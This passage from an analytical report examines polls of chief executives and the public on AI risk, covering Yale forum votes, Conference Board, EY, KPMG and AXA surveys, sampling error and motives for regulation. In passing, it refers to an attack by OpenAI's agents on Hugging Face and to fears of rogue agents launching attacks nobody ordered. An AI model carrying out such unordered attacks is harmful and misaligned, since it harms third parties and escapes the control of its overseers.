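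Missing answers can distort the result far more. Suppose that 200 executives could have answered in 2023 (an invented figure) and that 50 of the 119 who did answer said yes. If the other 81 would all have said no, the true share is 50 out of 200, or 25 percent. If they would all have said yes, it is 131 out of 200, or 65.5 percent. With 1,000 eligible executives, the range runs from 5 to 93 percent, so we could infer almost nothing about the whole group from the vote without some assumption about the people who didn't answer.

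Nobody has published the real number for 2023, and accounts of the September 2025 forum differ. Axios reported that 70 of the executives who attended took the survey, Quartz reported that Yale surveyed "the more than 70 CEOs in attendance", and Sonnenfeld and Henriques wrote that over 100 business leaders were there. If 70 out of 100 voted again in September 2026, about 65 of them rejected "hoax". Between 65 and 95 percent of the business leaders in the room would then reject it, depending on the views of the 30 who didn't vote. The result is therefore fairly reliable for the leaders who attended, but it may not hold for executives elsewhere.

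Good polls of the public also miss most of the people they try to reach. In one survey by AP-NORC (2025), a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, 26.1 percent of the households approached had joined the panel, 77.8 percent of those had stayed, and 13.7 percent of the members invited completed the survey. Multiplying these figures gives an overall response rate of 2.8 percent. Pew Research Center got answers from 91 percent of the panel members it sampled in August 2024, but its response rate was only 3 percent once it counted people who had refused to join or had dropped out.

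These polls are still much better evidence than a show of hands. Their organisers select people at random from nearly the whole population, so they can see which groups are underrepresented and give more weight to the members of those groups who did answer. They also report the resulting loss of precision. The simple formula gives a margin of error of 2.9 points for AP-NORC's 1,175 respondents, but AP-NORC reported 4.0 to account for weighting and the sampling method. Yale has no comparable list of chief executives to weight against, or at least has not published one.

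### Who accepts the invitation

Executives know who is hosting when they decide whether to attend. In June 2026, Fortune published an article by Sonnenfeld headlined "Trump mistakes the bully pulpit for bullying leadership". In a May article, Sonnenfeld and co-authors including the AI critic Gary Marcus complained that the United States had 1,200 AI bills and no good test for any of them. Executives who admire the president may well stay away, while those with a grievance have a reason to attend.

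However, Sonnenfeld and Henriques described their guests in September 2025 as "primarily Republicans", and wrote that senators from both parties and some senior Trump officials had joined them. This is some reassurance, but it is the hosts' own description, and they gave no count. Republicans who accept Sonnenfeld's invitations may also be less supportive of Trump than Republicans who don't. The hosts dismissed the technology bosses who praise Trump as "decidedly not representative of the leadership class", but gave no evidence that their own guests are any more representative.

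Judging by polls of the public, the party mix at Yale probably had a modest effect on answers about danger. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, covered in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 40 percent of Democrats saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, compared with 24 percent of Republicans. If executives divide by party as other Americans do, the share seeing a high risk would be only 16 points higher in a room full of Democrats than in a room full of Republicans. In a September poll for Politico, covered in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17 percent on each side gave the most pessimistic answer, that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The party mix could have had a much larger effect on a question about whether Trump was right.

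Guests may differ from other executives in more than political party. Executives who spend a day discussing policy probably follow AI news more closely than those who don't attend, and may expect more from government.

Some evidence suggests that the guests don't simply vote against Trump in these polls whenever they can. By Brady's count, 74 percent expected him to address AI safety with Xi, a fairly generous forecast. The 93 percent result also surprised Sonnenfeld, who knows his audience well.

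### Naming the president

In September 2025, Yale asked executives whether tariffs had been "helpful or harmful to your business", as Chief Executive printed the question. It also asked whether President Trump was acting in America's best interest by pressing the head of the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates. Executives can answer the tariff question from their company's accounts, but the Federal Reserve question required them to judge a politician, as did the "hoax" question a year later.

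Trump's posts had also mocked the technology chiefs who wanted oversight. An executive who felt insulted on their behalf, or who was tired of the president, could vote against him without having thought much about AI.

The order of the questions may also have affected the answers, but no published account gives it. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, the write-up of a December 2025 poll, warns that wording and order can influence results, a risk that a margin of error does not cover. If the executives had just voted that the danger was not a hoax, the wish to be consistent would have pushed them towards wanting Trump to discuss it with Xi.

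The executives voted a day after Trump's posts, but that timing probably affected their reaction to the posts more than their underlying views. The public's broad attitudes to AI changed rather little that year. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in late September that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. If the executives had voted in a calmer month, the majority on "hoax" might have been smaller, but the level of worry much the same.

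### Candour and carelessness

The best argument for these polls is that they are anonymous, since many executives avoid criticising Trump in public. After a Washington conference with 500 chief executives in April 2026, Smith (2026) suggested in *A resilient economy, despite it all* that they did not want to lose an administration that would take their calls and try to fix their problems, a softer motive than fear. He noticed a wider gap than ever before in his time in Washington between what people said on the record and what they said under the Chatham House rule. Questionnaires that named respondents would probably have missed much of this private opinion.

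The drawback is that executives face no consequences for a careless answer. Someone who presses a button between two speeches may not have thought about the subject before. Anonymous votes can also serve as protest. According to jabarpos.id, the executives polled in September 2026 used the poll to express their concern collectively. If they expected Sonnenfeld to pass the results to the press, as he had done before, some may have voted for the answer they wanted the White House to read, even if their own view was milder.

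Smith's impressions also show how much can depend on the meeting. He found that optimism about AI had replaced "something closer to panic" among the business leaders at his conference. This doesn't contradict the Yale vote, because they were talking mostly about the economy and the attack on Hugging Face was still three months away. But that conference alone would give a very different idea of what chief executives think about AI.

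### Which results become news

In June 2023, CNN and other outlets led with the 42 percent figure. A headline saying that most of the chief executives polled thought AI could never destroy humanity would have been just as accurate, but it would have spread less widely.

Reporting a change as a relative increase can also exaggerate it. Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that surveys the public, investors and corporate leaders, wrote that the share of corporate leaders expecting large-scale job losses within two to three years had "jumped 70%" between spring and summer. The share rose nine percentage points, from 13 to 22 percent.

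Selective reporting probably makes the published results more dramatic than the full set, even if each result is accurate. The number of alarming polls therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence of how alarmed executives are.

### What the public told pollsters in the same weeks

Pollsters surveyed Americans about AI repeatedly in September and early October 2026, with far larger samples than Yale's. These polls did not rely on Sonnenfeld's guest list, so their results offer an outside check. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the Quinnipiac poll's sample, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports the AP-NORC results.

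| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Results | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity 17%; significant risk 20%; moderate risk 26% | The Blaze |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 | Most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | CBS News |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 | Safe development matters more than staying ahead 73%; the reverse 23% | The Straits Times |
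| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival 73%; for independent safety standards, even if they slow development, 86% | Quinnipiac University Poll; Al-Ahed News |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | Not stated | AI is developing too fast 64%; very or extremely important that government keeps it under human control, about 80% | Los Angeles Times |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | October | Not stated | High risk of human extinction 33% | The Pulse of NH |

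The share of Americans who fear extinction ranges from 17 to 73 percent in these polls, depending on the question, but the polls agree more than that range suggests. About a third of the public or slightly more is strongly worried: 38 percent were "very concerned" in the Quinnipiac poll, 37 percent chose one of the top two levels of risk in the Politico poll, and the figure in the ABC poll was 33 percent. Quinnipiac's 73 percent also includes the 35 percent who were "somewhat concerned". Yale's 42 percent from 2023 is not comparable, because the word "could" also covered people who saw only a slight chance.

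"Not sure" answers matter almost as much. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent called a slowdown in AI development a good thing, 13 percent called it a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or gave no answer. The 55 percent is much lower than the 77 percent who told Quinnipiac that companies should slow down or stop, but among those who took a side in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 81 percent were in favour.

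Two similar figures can also hide a difference. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put that share at 63 percent in February, and AP-NORC put it at 64 percent in the autumn. But 16 percent of Pew's respondents were not sure, while nearly everyone in AP-NORC's poll picked a speed. Among those who picked one, the share saying "too quickly" fell from 75 to about 65 percent. The headline figures don't show whether opinion softened or whether people who would have told Pew they were unsure chose "about right" when AP-NORC asked them.

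The same caution applies when the executives seem to agree with the public. At Yale, 88 percent wanted Trump to raise AI safety with Xi, which is close to the 86 percent in Quinnipiac's poll who supported independent standards. But the Yale question was about holding a conversation, while the standards in Quinnipiac's question would place a legal duty on companies. The similarity makes it less likely that Sonnenfeld's guests hold eccentric views, but it doesn't show that they represent other executives. Even if only 60 percent of American chief executives wanted Trump to raise the subject, a guest list weighted toward supporters of the idea could have produced 88 percent at Yale, with no change in the public polls.

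The executives' answers are also less remarkable because the public gives similar ones. Quinnipiac found that 91 percent of Americans thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. When nearly everyone supports safety measures in general terms, support from 88 percent of a group of executives is weak evidence that they know something others do not.

The closest finding on the public's expectations is from May, when two-thirds of Americans thought government policy certainly or probably would not ensure appropriate use of AI (CBS News, 2026). This resembles the secondhand claim that about three quarters of the executives expected no push for shared limits. But it doesn't show which account of the Yale vote is correct, because the public was judging government policy in general rather than one president's plans for one meeting.

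### What a better survey would need

The first requirement is a list of the people the survey is about, such as the chief executives of the 500 largest American companies. Pew Research Center (2025) compiled a similar list of AI experts, drawn from authors and presenters in the field, and got answers from 1,013 of them. It kept that survey open for eleven weeks, compared with one week for its survey of the public, which suggests that busy specialists need longer to respond.

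A pollster with a list of 500 executives would do better to pick 100 at random and follow up repeatedly than to write to all 500 and accept whoever replied. If 80 of the 100 answered, the unknown answers of the other 20 would leave a worst-case range of 20 points, on top of a sampling margin of about 10 points either way. If 200 of the 500 answered, the sample would be larger, but the 300 missing answers would leave a range of 60 points.

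The pollster would then publish the full text of every question, with its answer options, position in the poll and number of votes, including uninteresting results. The pollster could measure the effect of naming Trump by giving a random half of the executives wording that mentions him and the other half wording that does not.

Asking for probabilities would fix the worst fault of the 2023 question. Two groups of 100 executives could each include 42 who say AI could destroy humanity within ten years and 58 who put the chance at zero. If the 42 each mean a 50 percent chance in one group and one in a thousand in the other, the group averages are 21 percent and 0.04 percent. Both groups would get the same score on Yale's question. Many people find small probabilities hard to judge, and a graded scale like Politico's would be easier for them, although "moderate risk" will mean different things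 to different people.

A probability estimate still doesn't show how much risk someone would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports on a survey of national security professionals that covered both. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the work, so the exact wording is worth checking closely. But asking about both would suit chief executives well, since their work involves weighing risks against returns.

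Finally, the pollster would have to repeat the survey to measure change. Even with two random samples of 119, the share answering "could" would have to move by about 13 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Each round would need roughly 135 randomly chosen leaders for Just Capital's nine-point rise in expected job losses to meet the same standard. Surveying the same executives every year would reveal smaller shifts, because differences between two groups of people would no longer affect the comparison.

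## What do larger surveys show executives fear from AI?

Unlike Yale's pollsters, the Conference Board repeats its surveys with similar questions and asks executives to weigh AI against other threats. Many of the chief executives surveyed count AI among the main risks to business. None of the published results concerns a danger to humanity.

### AI in The Conference Board's rankings

In The Conference Board's C-Suite Outlook 2026 survey, run in October and November 2025, 30 percent of chief executives worldwide named AI as a shift that would hurt their business in 2026. The share was highest in the United States, at 38 percent (The Conference Board, 2026). Worldwide, AI came first on a list of "societal, demographic, and technological" shifts, ahead of political polarization (26 percent) and climate events (17 percent).

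The Conference Board found that other senior leaders named AI more often than chief executives did, at 38 percent of the wider C-suite and 39 percent of board members. A random sample of 771 chief executives would have a margin of error of about 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. One guess is that finance, technology and legal chiefs see failed AI projects sooner. A headline about what "executives" fear can overstate how concerned chief executives are.

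According to the press release, the 38 percent said that AI "will have a negative impact on their companies". The executives were choosing from a list, so this wording makes their answer sound more like an overall judgment of AI than it was. Those who chose something else may also have expected AI to do some harm, and those who chose AI may still have expected it to do more good than harm. AI and other technology was also the most popular investment priority among chief executives.

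The higher figure of 60 percent comes from a different survey, conducted each quarter by The Conference Board and the Business Council, an association of chief executives. It asks the heads of large American companies about the economy and the main risks to their industries. The Conference Board's *CEO Confidence Rose Significantly in Q1 2026* (2026) ranked "AI and new technology" as the top industry risk, "just edging out geopolitical risks", but gave no percentage. The 60 percent appears in Axios' *Even the CEOs are worried about AI now* (2026), which adds that AI led the ranking for the first time since it was added to the survey in 2024.

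AI was only one percentage point ahead of both geopolitical instability and cyber risks, according to CIO Dive, a trade publication for technology managers. Among 142 chief executives, that is 85 people against 84.

The table shows the last five quarters. The respondent count for late 2025 comes from Georgia CEO's *CEO Confidence Ticked Down to Further Below Neutral in Q4* (2025). The May and July results come from The Conference Board's *CEO Confidence Tumbled in Q2 2026* (2026) and *CEO Confidence Increased in Q3 2026* (2026). For the latest quarter, neither Peck's *CEO confidence drops into negative territory* (2026) nor EconoTimes' *U.S. CEO Confidence Index Falls to 46 as Economic Outlook Weakens* (2026) gives a share for AI.

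| Dates of survey | Chief executives | AI and new technology | Cyber | Geopolitics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September–6 October 2025 | 130 | 53% | 56% | 59% |
| 3–16 February 2026 | 142 | 60% | 59% | 59% |
| 4–18 May 2026 | 141 | Not given; below geopolitics | Nearly two-thirds | 62% |
| 13–27 July 2026 | 136 | 58% | 63% | 53% |
| 21 September–5 October 2026 | 131 | Among the top three | Among the top three | Among the top three |

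The share of respondents citing AI as a risk was 60 percent in February and 58 percent in July, and AI lost first place because cyber risk rose. Even the earlier increase from 53 to 60 percent, which put AI first, could be due to chance. With random samples of this size, the share would have to change by about 12 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, although a smaller change would be enough if many of the same people answer each time.

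The latest survey began six days after the Yale vote of September 2026. Peck reported that concern about cybersecurity, AI and geopolitics had risen significantly in three months, and EconoTimes reported that the chief executives rated all three risks as more intense than before. So the heads of large companies grew more worried over that summer, and this result doesn't depend on which executives Sonnenfeld invited.

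These quarterly samples are barely larger than Yale's 2023 survey of 119 chief executives, but they have the advantage of describing a small, well-defined group. If all 142 February respondents ran Fortune 500 companies, as Axios reported, they were 28 percent of Fortune 500 chief executives. Depending on the views of the other 358, the share of the whole group who saw AI as a top risk was somewhere between 17 and 89 percent.

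### Why the rankings disagree

EY-Parthenon, the strategy consulting arm of the accounting firm EY, asked chief executives to choose up to two of eight options as the most significant risks to their business over the next 12 months. Geopolitical tensions, instability and conflicts came first, chosen by 56 percent, according to *Can disciplined ambition unlock growth in a volatile global economy?* (2026). Another option was "Technology disruption, including AI-related risks".

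Timing explains part of the difference. The Conference Board survey put AI first in the first half of February 2026, before the war in Iran began around the end of that month. EY-Parthenon surveyed its chief executives from mid-March through April, in the first weeks of the war. In its previous survey, in September 2025, only 28 percent had chosen geopolitics. Technology disruption and AI, "combined with access to talent", ranked highest then.

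But timing can't fully explain the difference, because the two organisations' results also differed in the autumn of 2025, when they ran their surveys within weeks of each other. Geopolitics topped The Conference Board's list at 59 percent, more than twice its share in EY-Parthenon's survey, and AI came third.

The limit on choices probably matters a lot. EY-Parthenon's respondents could choose at most two options, so the shares can add up to no more than 200 percent. Geopolitics received 56 points, which left at most 144 for the other seven options, or about 21 percent each on average. An option could therefore rank second in EY-Parthenon's survey with a share that would look negligible in The Conference Board's ranking.

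The Conference Board evidently allows more than two answers. In late 2025, 48 percent of chief executives also named trade and tariffs, according to the South Korean newspaper Herald Business, in *축복인가 재앙인가...美 CEO들 “산업 최대 위험 요소는 AI*. Together with the shares for the three leading risks, that makes 216 percent, so some chief executives must have marked at least three. This may also explain why the war affected the two surveys so differently. Chief executives with several choices could have marked geopolitics both before and after the war began, and its share in The Conference Board's survey rose only from 59 to 62 percent between February and May. In EY-Parthenon's survey, where its share doubled, a chief executive who had already made two choices had to drop one to add geopolitics.

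AI's rank also depends on how a survey groups the risks. The Conference Board's annual survey used separate lists, so chief executives compared AI with polarization and climate but not with recession or cyberattacks. AI ranked first on its list, but with a smaller share than recession received on the economic list (36 percent of chief executives worldwide) or cyberattacks received on the geopolitical list (47 percent). On a single list, AI might well have ranked third or lower.

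The labels are also broad. "AI and new technology" covers robots and quantum computers as well as chatbots, and a chief executive who fears that criminals will use AI to break into the company's systems could reasonably tick "cyber" instead. The published share for AI could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of concern about AI itself.

Surveys also differ in whether they ask about the respondent's company or its industry. In The Conference Board's annual survey in the autumn of 2025, 38 percent of American chief executives said AI would hurt their own business, while 53 percent in the quarterly survey called it a top risk to their industry. A bank's chief executive who expects AI to ruin slower banks could consider it a risk to the industry but not to their own company. The 15-point gap could also arise because the annual survey includes smaller companies and its AI question came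 with a different list of options.

For its 2026 Global CEO Outlook, the accounting firm KPMG asked 1,400 chief executives about threats to growth. People Matters' *31% flag cyber risks, 28% cite economic uncertainty* lists the leading answers as cyber and data security (31 percent), economic uncertainty (28 percent), and geopolitical instability and regulatory pressure (26 percent each). AI is not among them. However, Egon Zehnder (2026), a firm that recruits senior executives, found that AI was the "most critical challenge" facing chief executives. These findings could both be true, because a challenge can be something a company has to get right as well as something that might harm it.

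### What executives mean by AI risk

A tick next to "AI" doesn't show what the executive fears about it. The Conference Board's explanation, that companies are adopting AI faster than they can manage it, is plausible, but it is an interpretation and not something the respondents said. Answers to follow-up questions in the same surveys are more direct evidence. The next table gives the closest published result for each kind of risk. Some of the KPMG figures come from People Matters' *AI, cybersecurity and talent gaps dominate CEOs' business priorities in 2026*.

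| Possible harm | Closest published result | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Poor returns | Improving data to measure returns is the top AI priority for 33% worldwide and 46% in the US; cost is an obstacle to using AI for 51% | The Conference Board (annual); KPMG |
| Disruption by competitors | No separate figure; 56% expect AI to have only a moderate impact on their industry | The Conference Board (May 2026) |
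| Cyberattack | 94% name cybersecurity threats among their top AI-related concerns | The Conference Board (September–October 2026) |
| Legal liability | No separate figure; 41% call differences in regulation between countries an obstacle | KPMG |
| Loss of trust | Ethical issues, including privacy, bias and transparency, are an obstacle for 57% | KPMG |
| Loss of control over AI decisions | No separate figure; "accountability" is one of the ethical issues in the 57% | KPMG |

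The evidence is by far the strongest for fear of cyberattack. The 94 percent figure, about 123 of 131 chief executives, is the only one in the table based on respondents saying directly what worried them about AI. Cyber risk also rose in KPMG's results, from third place (23 percent) in 2025 to first (31 percent) in 2026, according to *景氣信心降、AI投資仍熱！* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. EY-Parthenon also noted growing concern that advances in AI could defeat existing cyber defences.

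The chief executives gave the 94 percent answer about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the attack may have influenced them. The figure combines at least two fears. One is that criminals or hostile states will use AI to attack the company. The other is that AI systems will carry out attacks nobody ordered, which is what worried Amodei. Only the second involves a loss of control, and the published result doesn't show how many chief executives had it in mind.

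If the executives at Yale's September meeting shared this worry about cybersecurity, nearly all of them had a reason unrelated to human extinction to reject Trump's "hoax" claim.

Fear of competitors is harder to measure. It was in the news in early 2026, when Axios described how a viral report, or an announcement by a trucking firm that used to sell karaoke machines, could make an established company's shares fall sharply. One South American metals executive told EY-Parthenon that many leaders underestimated how quickly AI and automation would change costs and competition in industries like steel. But when The Conference Board asked chief executives in May whether AI would transform their industry, most said it would have only a moderate impact. Many of those who call AI a top risk may therefore expect a few difficult years rather than the end of their business.

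Poor returns are a more ordinary worry. A media executive in North America told EY-Parthenon that companies were under pressure to keep up with AI "without overspending", and had to invest before the benefits were proven. An executive who names AI as a risk may fear spending too little on it or too much.

Legal liability seems to have worried executives less, at least in February 2026. In the quarter when AI rose to the top of The Conference Board's ranking, financial and economic risks replaced legal and regulatory risks in the leading group. This evidence is indirect, since a chief executive worried about lawsuits over an AI product could have ticked "AI" but not "legal".

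KPMG's 57 percent for ethical issues came from a question about obstacles to introducing AI, so it isn't clear evidence of moral concern. An executive might choose "ethics" because biased software would wrong people, or because complaints about bias would delay the project. "Accountability" is similarly vague. It could mean deciding which manager answers for an AI system's bad decision, or doubting that anyone can control the system at all. Brady heard "fears of rogue agents" at the Yale meeting in September 2026, but no published result from the larger surveys shows how common those fears are among chief executives.

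### The missing question about catastrophe

None of the published results from the Conference Board, EY-Parthenon and KPMG surveys comes from a question about catastrophic risk. The surveys' other questions were unlikely to reveal fears of it. EY-Parthenon asked about the next 12 months and The Conference Board's annual survey covered 2026, so a chief executive who expected a disaster later than that had no reason to mention it.

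Some business surveys ask about harm beyond the company itself. KPMG asked chief executives about the environmental effects of using more AI, and 95 percent were concerned, United Daily News reported. Just Capital asked corporate leaders about large-scale job losses. AXA asked about AI as an existential threat, but its respondents were risk specialists and members of the public.

The claim that chief executives fear for humanity therefore rests on event polls, and mostly on one of them. Only the Yale survey of June 2023 is known to have asked chief executives whether AI could destroy humanity, and about 50 people said it could. The larger surveys don't contradict this result, because they asked about harm to business. Most heads of large companies expected AI to have a moderate impact on their industries, which suggests that few were planning for an upheaval. But this is little evidence about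 whether they feared human extinction, since a company can't do much to plan for it.

The Conference Board could easily fill this gap by adding a question about catastrophe to its quarterly survey, which would reach the heads of more than a hundred large American companies. It already adds special questions to the survey, as it did in May 2026 when it asked about AI adoption.

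## Do executives want AI regulated, and do they think governments can do it?

The larger surveys don't cover catastrophe, but some include questions about government. Many chief executives want more AI regulation, many find the existing rules a burden, and most seem to doubt that regulators can keep up with the technology.

### Support for more rules

The most direct answer comes from KPMG's 2025 survey of 1,350 chief executives. Of the 400 in the Asia-Pacific region, 48 percent said that governments should increase AI regulation, according to an article by KPMG. KPMG did not report how many of the other 52 percent wanted less regulation and how many were content with the existing rules.

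A poll of the American public shows how much that missing figure matters. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026 and only 12 percent wanted less. The executives may be less keen on regulation than the public, but the two groups answered a year apart and mostly in different countries.

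KPMG also asks chief executives worldwide what makes AI hard to introduce, and one possible answer is a lack of regulation. According to the Cypriot business site CBN, 50 percent gave that answer in 2023, the same share that cited a lack of technical capability, while 57 percent cited ethical challenges and 55 percent cited cost. *What keeps CEOs up at night*, Malvern's article in an accountants' magazine, reports that the share citing a lack of regulation was again 50 percent in 2025. The 2023 survey covered 1,325 chief executives in 11 countries, all at companies with revenues above $500 million, according to KPMG's *Charting a course through complexity* (2023).

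Fox Business' *Cost of living, return to office, AI top KPMG CEO survey* reported a much higher figure that year, with 81 percent worried that a lack of regulation might stop their companies from profiting and growing as much as they could. This question was about a commercial harm, while the other was about obstacles to using AI.

Executives can call a lack of rules an obstacle without wanting strict ones. A bank that wants to use AI to decide on loans may hold back because it doesn't know whether a regulator will later object. Any clear rule, lenient or strict, would solve that problem. The 50 percent therefore includes both executives who want AI restrained and others who want permission to use it.

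### Rules as an obstacle

In EY-Parthenon's spring 2026 survey of 1,200 chief executives, 30 percent said AI rules were making compliance and operations more complex, and 38 percent said fragmented, changing regulation was a barrier to using AI on a large scale (EY, *Geopolitics tops the CEO Agenda as leaders tighten focus on profitability*, 2026).

EY wrote in its summary that regulation and skills gaps "threaten to slow progress". That is a fair reading of the 38 percent, but the same survey gives little sign that rules were putting companies off AI. Eighty percent of the chief executives planned to increase their spending on it in 2026, and 1 percent planned to cut it. Regulation may delay companies' AI projects without reducing their spending.

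The 38 percent were also complaining more about the form of the rules than about their strictness. A company that must follow one law in Europe, another in China and several more in American states might prefer a single law, even a demanding one. The 41 percent in KPMG's 2026 survey who called differing levels of regulation an obstacle to AI could have had the same preference.

*Bank CEOs bullish on growth as regulation becomes top threat* (Martin, 2026) reports that bank chief executives named regulation in general as their top threat in KPMG's 2026 survey. Yet 82 percent of them expected solid earnings growth. Banks are used to heavy regulation, so "threat" may mean a cost they expect to manage. People Matters reported that 36 percent of chief executives across all industries were investing in compliance and regulatory reporting. Neither result separates AI rules from tax, environmental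 or financial rules.

In a widely reported 2026 result, 66 percent of the chief executives expected the pace of AI regulation to become a barrier to their organisation's success, according to People Matters. That could mean rules are arriving too fast or too slowly. Malvern's description of the 2025 result suggests they meant too slowly, because nearly 70 percent said that year that the barrier would be regulation's ability to keep up with the technology.

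In KPMG's Asia-Pacific results, 65 percent saw the pace of AI regulation as a barrier and 48 percent wanted more regulation, which KPMG called "contradicting sentiments". The two answers conflict only if the barrier is too much regulation, which seems to be how KPMG understood it. At least 13 percent (48 + 65 − 100) must have given both answers, and an executive who thought governments were too slow would have had good reason to do so.

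### Doubts about governments

If "too slowly" is the right reading, about two-thirds of the heads of large companies doubt that regulators can keep pace. This is the closest KPMG's published results come to showing whether they think governments are competent. The more direct questions were asked of people who do not run companies.

In AXA's 2023 survey of risk specialists, 7 percent thought public authorities were ready to deal with AI and 16 percent thought companies were, Carrier Management reported. Almost two-thirds wanted a pause in research on AI and other disruptive technologies. AXA published the results on the day President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI safety testing, so the specialists had answered before the order came out.

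For AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026), the polling company Ipsos questioned 4,345 specialists in 62 countries and regions, who ranked AI and big data above climate change for the first time. Only 9 percent thought authorities were well enough prepared for AI, according to *Quels risques menaceront nos sociétés dans les 5 à 10 prochaines années ?* (2026), an article in the French business magazine L'ADN. The 2025 figures in the table come from that article and AXA's *Future Risks Report 2025* (2025).

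| AXA survey | Risk specialists | Countries | Think authorities are ready for AI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Almost 3,500 | 50 | 7% | Carrier Management |
| 2025 | 3,595 | 57 | 11% | AXA; L'ADN |
| 2026 | 4,345 | 62, including regions | 9% | L'ADN |

According to L'ADN, the 9 percent is a share of the specialists who picked AI as one of their five main risks. The 2023 figure probably has the same basis, although Carrier Management applied it to the whole sample. The share among all the specialists could be higher, because those who put AI among the greatest dangers may well be more pessimistic about governments than the rest.

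These specialists are not chief executives, nor are they independent of the sponsor. In 2026, 89 percent of them came from AXA and the rest from its professional networks. In 2025, AXA had sent the survey to its own experts and to outsiders, mainly clients and brokers. That year, 89 percent of the experts said that insurers would play a decisive part in managing new risks, and 61 percent said the same of national authorities, according to AXA's *In the face of global fragmentation, insurers are pillars of resilience*. The fall from 11 to 9 percent means very little because AXA changed both the panel and the list of risks in 2026.

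The specialists also rate governments poorly on other risks. Only 13 percent thought authorities were well prepared for climate change in 2026, and the share was as low for social fragmentation as for AI, according to Infobae's *Por primera vez, los expertos en riesgos temen más a la IA* (2026). Much of the low score for AI therefore reflects a general distrust of governments' planning. In Europe, only 3 percent of the specialists thought authorities were ready for AI, even though the European Union had passed a comprehensive AI law. The public is more trusting, with 33 percent saying in 2025 that authorities were ready for AI risks, according to Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025).

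The specialists wanted governments to do more, despite doubting them. They ranked stronger regulation as the most useful measure against AI risk (40 percent), followed by better frameworks for governing risk (36 percent), Infobae reported. They answered between mid-May and late June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Foreign policy experts are pessimistic too. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 of them what they expected of AI and its governance by 2035. Only 5 percent thought domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep up with AI, and more than 80 percent expected governance to be fragmented. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal conclude that governance is failing. Their conclusion summarises forecasts, but the forecasts do support it. These experts do not work for an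 insurer, so their answers make it less likely that the AXA results merely reflect insurers' opinion of governments.

More than 70 percent of the foreign policy experts thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. Some business leaders evidently agree. In *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Tim Walsh, who heads KPMG in the United States, said he was more optimistic than leaders who think it will take a disaster to put checks on AI, because some developers had already begun to pace their releases over safety concerns. His reason shows confidence in companies' restraint rather than in governments, and it comes from a man whose firm expects a "multi-billion dollar" business from the cyber defences it is building with its partners.

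### Why companies might support regulation

The simplest explanation for business support for regulation is that executives worry about what AI might do. Board Agenda reported that in a 2023 EY survey of 1,200 chief executives, 64 percent said companies were not doing enough to manage AI's unintended consequences, and 67 percent said business needed to focus on the ethics of AI. These answers show concern, but they are about what business should do, not government. EY's Andrea Guerzoni thought the worry partly reflected "sometimes dystopian" views in the media and wider culture.

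A pollster could isolate this motive by asking about a strict safety law that would raise the respondent's own costs, leave all existing local laws in place and cover small competitors' compliance costs. An executive who wanted simpler rules or an advantage over smaller firms would gain nothing from such a law, so support for it would be good evidence of real concern.

Executives may instead want one predictable rule in place of many, and this explanation best fits the published answers. Respondents complained about fragmentation in EY-Parthenon's survey and about differing rules in KPMG's, and the 81 percent in 2023 linked missing rules to lost profit. A company can plan around a known rule, even an expensive one, but it may have to rebuild a product for each new jurisdiction or abandon it when the law changes.

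A survey could test executives' reasons for wanting more regulation by asking only those who had already said they wanted it to choose between one lenient national law and several strict state laws. Those who mainly wanted predictability would choose the single law. Those worried about harm would lean towards the strict laws, and so might those who hoped that high compliance costs would hurt their rivals.

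That last motive, an advantage for large firms over small ones, depends on fixed costs. Suppose an AI law requires audits and legal work that cost every company $5 million a year (an invented figure). That is 1 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 0.1 percent for one with $5 billion. The larger company might welcome a law that it could easily afford and its smaller competitors could not. The experts Brandt and Segal surveyed had a related fear, regulatory capture, in which AI laboratories gain power over the governments meant to oversee them.

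KPMG cannot test this motive by comparing small firms with large ones, because it surveys only companies with revenues above $500 million. EY-Parthenon could begin to test it, because about 240 of its 1,200 respondents ran companies below that line and about 360 ran companies with revenues above $5 billion. With random samples of those sizes, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap of about 8 percentage points in support for regulation. But large companies also operate in more countries and have more to gain from uniform rules, so the gap alone would not show why they support regulation.

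A better test would describe the same law to everyone and tell a random half that the government would pay small companies' compliance costs. The subsidy would leave the law's protections and uniformity unchanged but remove large firms' advantage. If support among large firms' chief executives were much lower in that half, some of them probably wanted the advantage, although others might simply dislike the subsidy.

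The same executive can have all three motives. Existing surveys give reasonable evidence that executives want predictability, weaker evidence that concern leads them to want laws, and almost no evidence on whether they hope to burden smaller competitors.

### Agreements between countries

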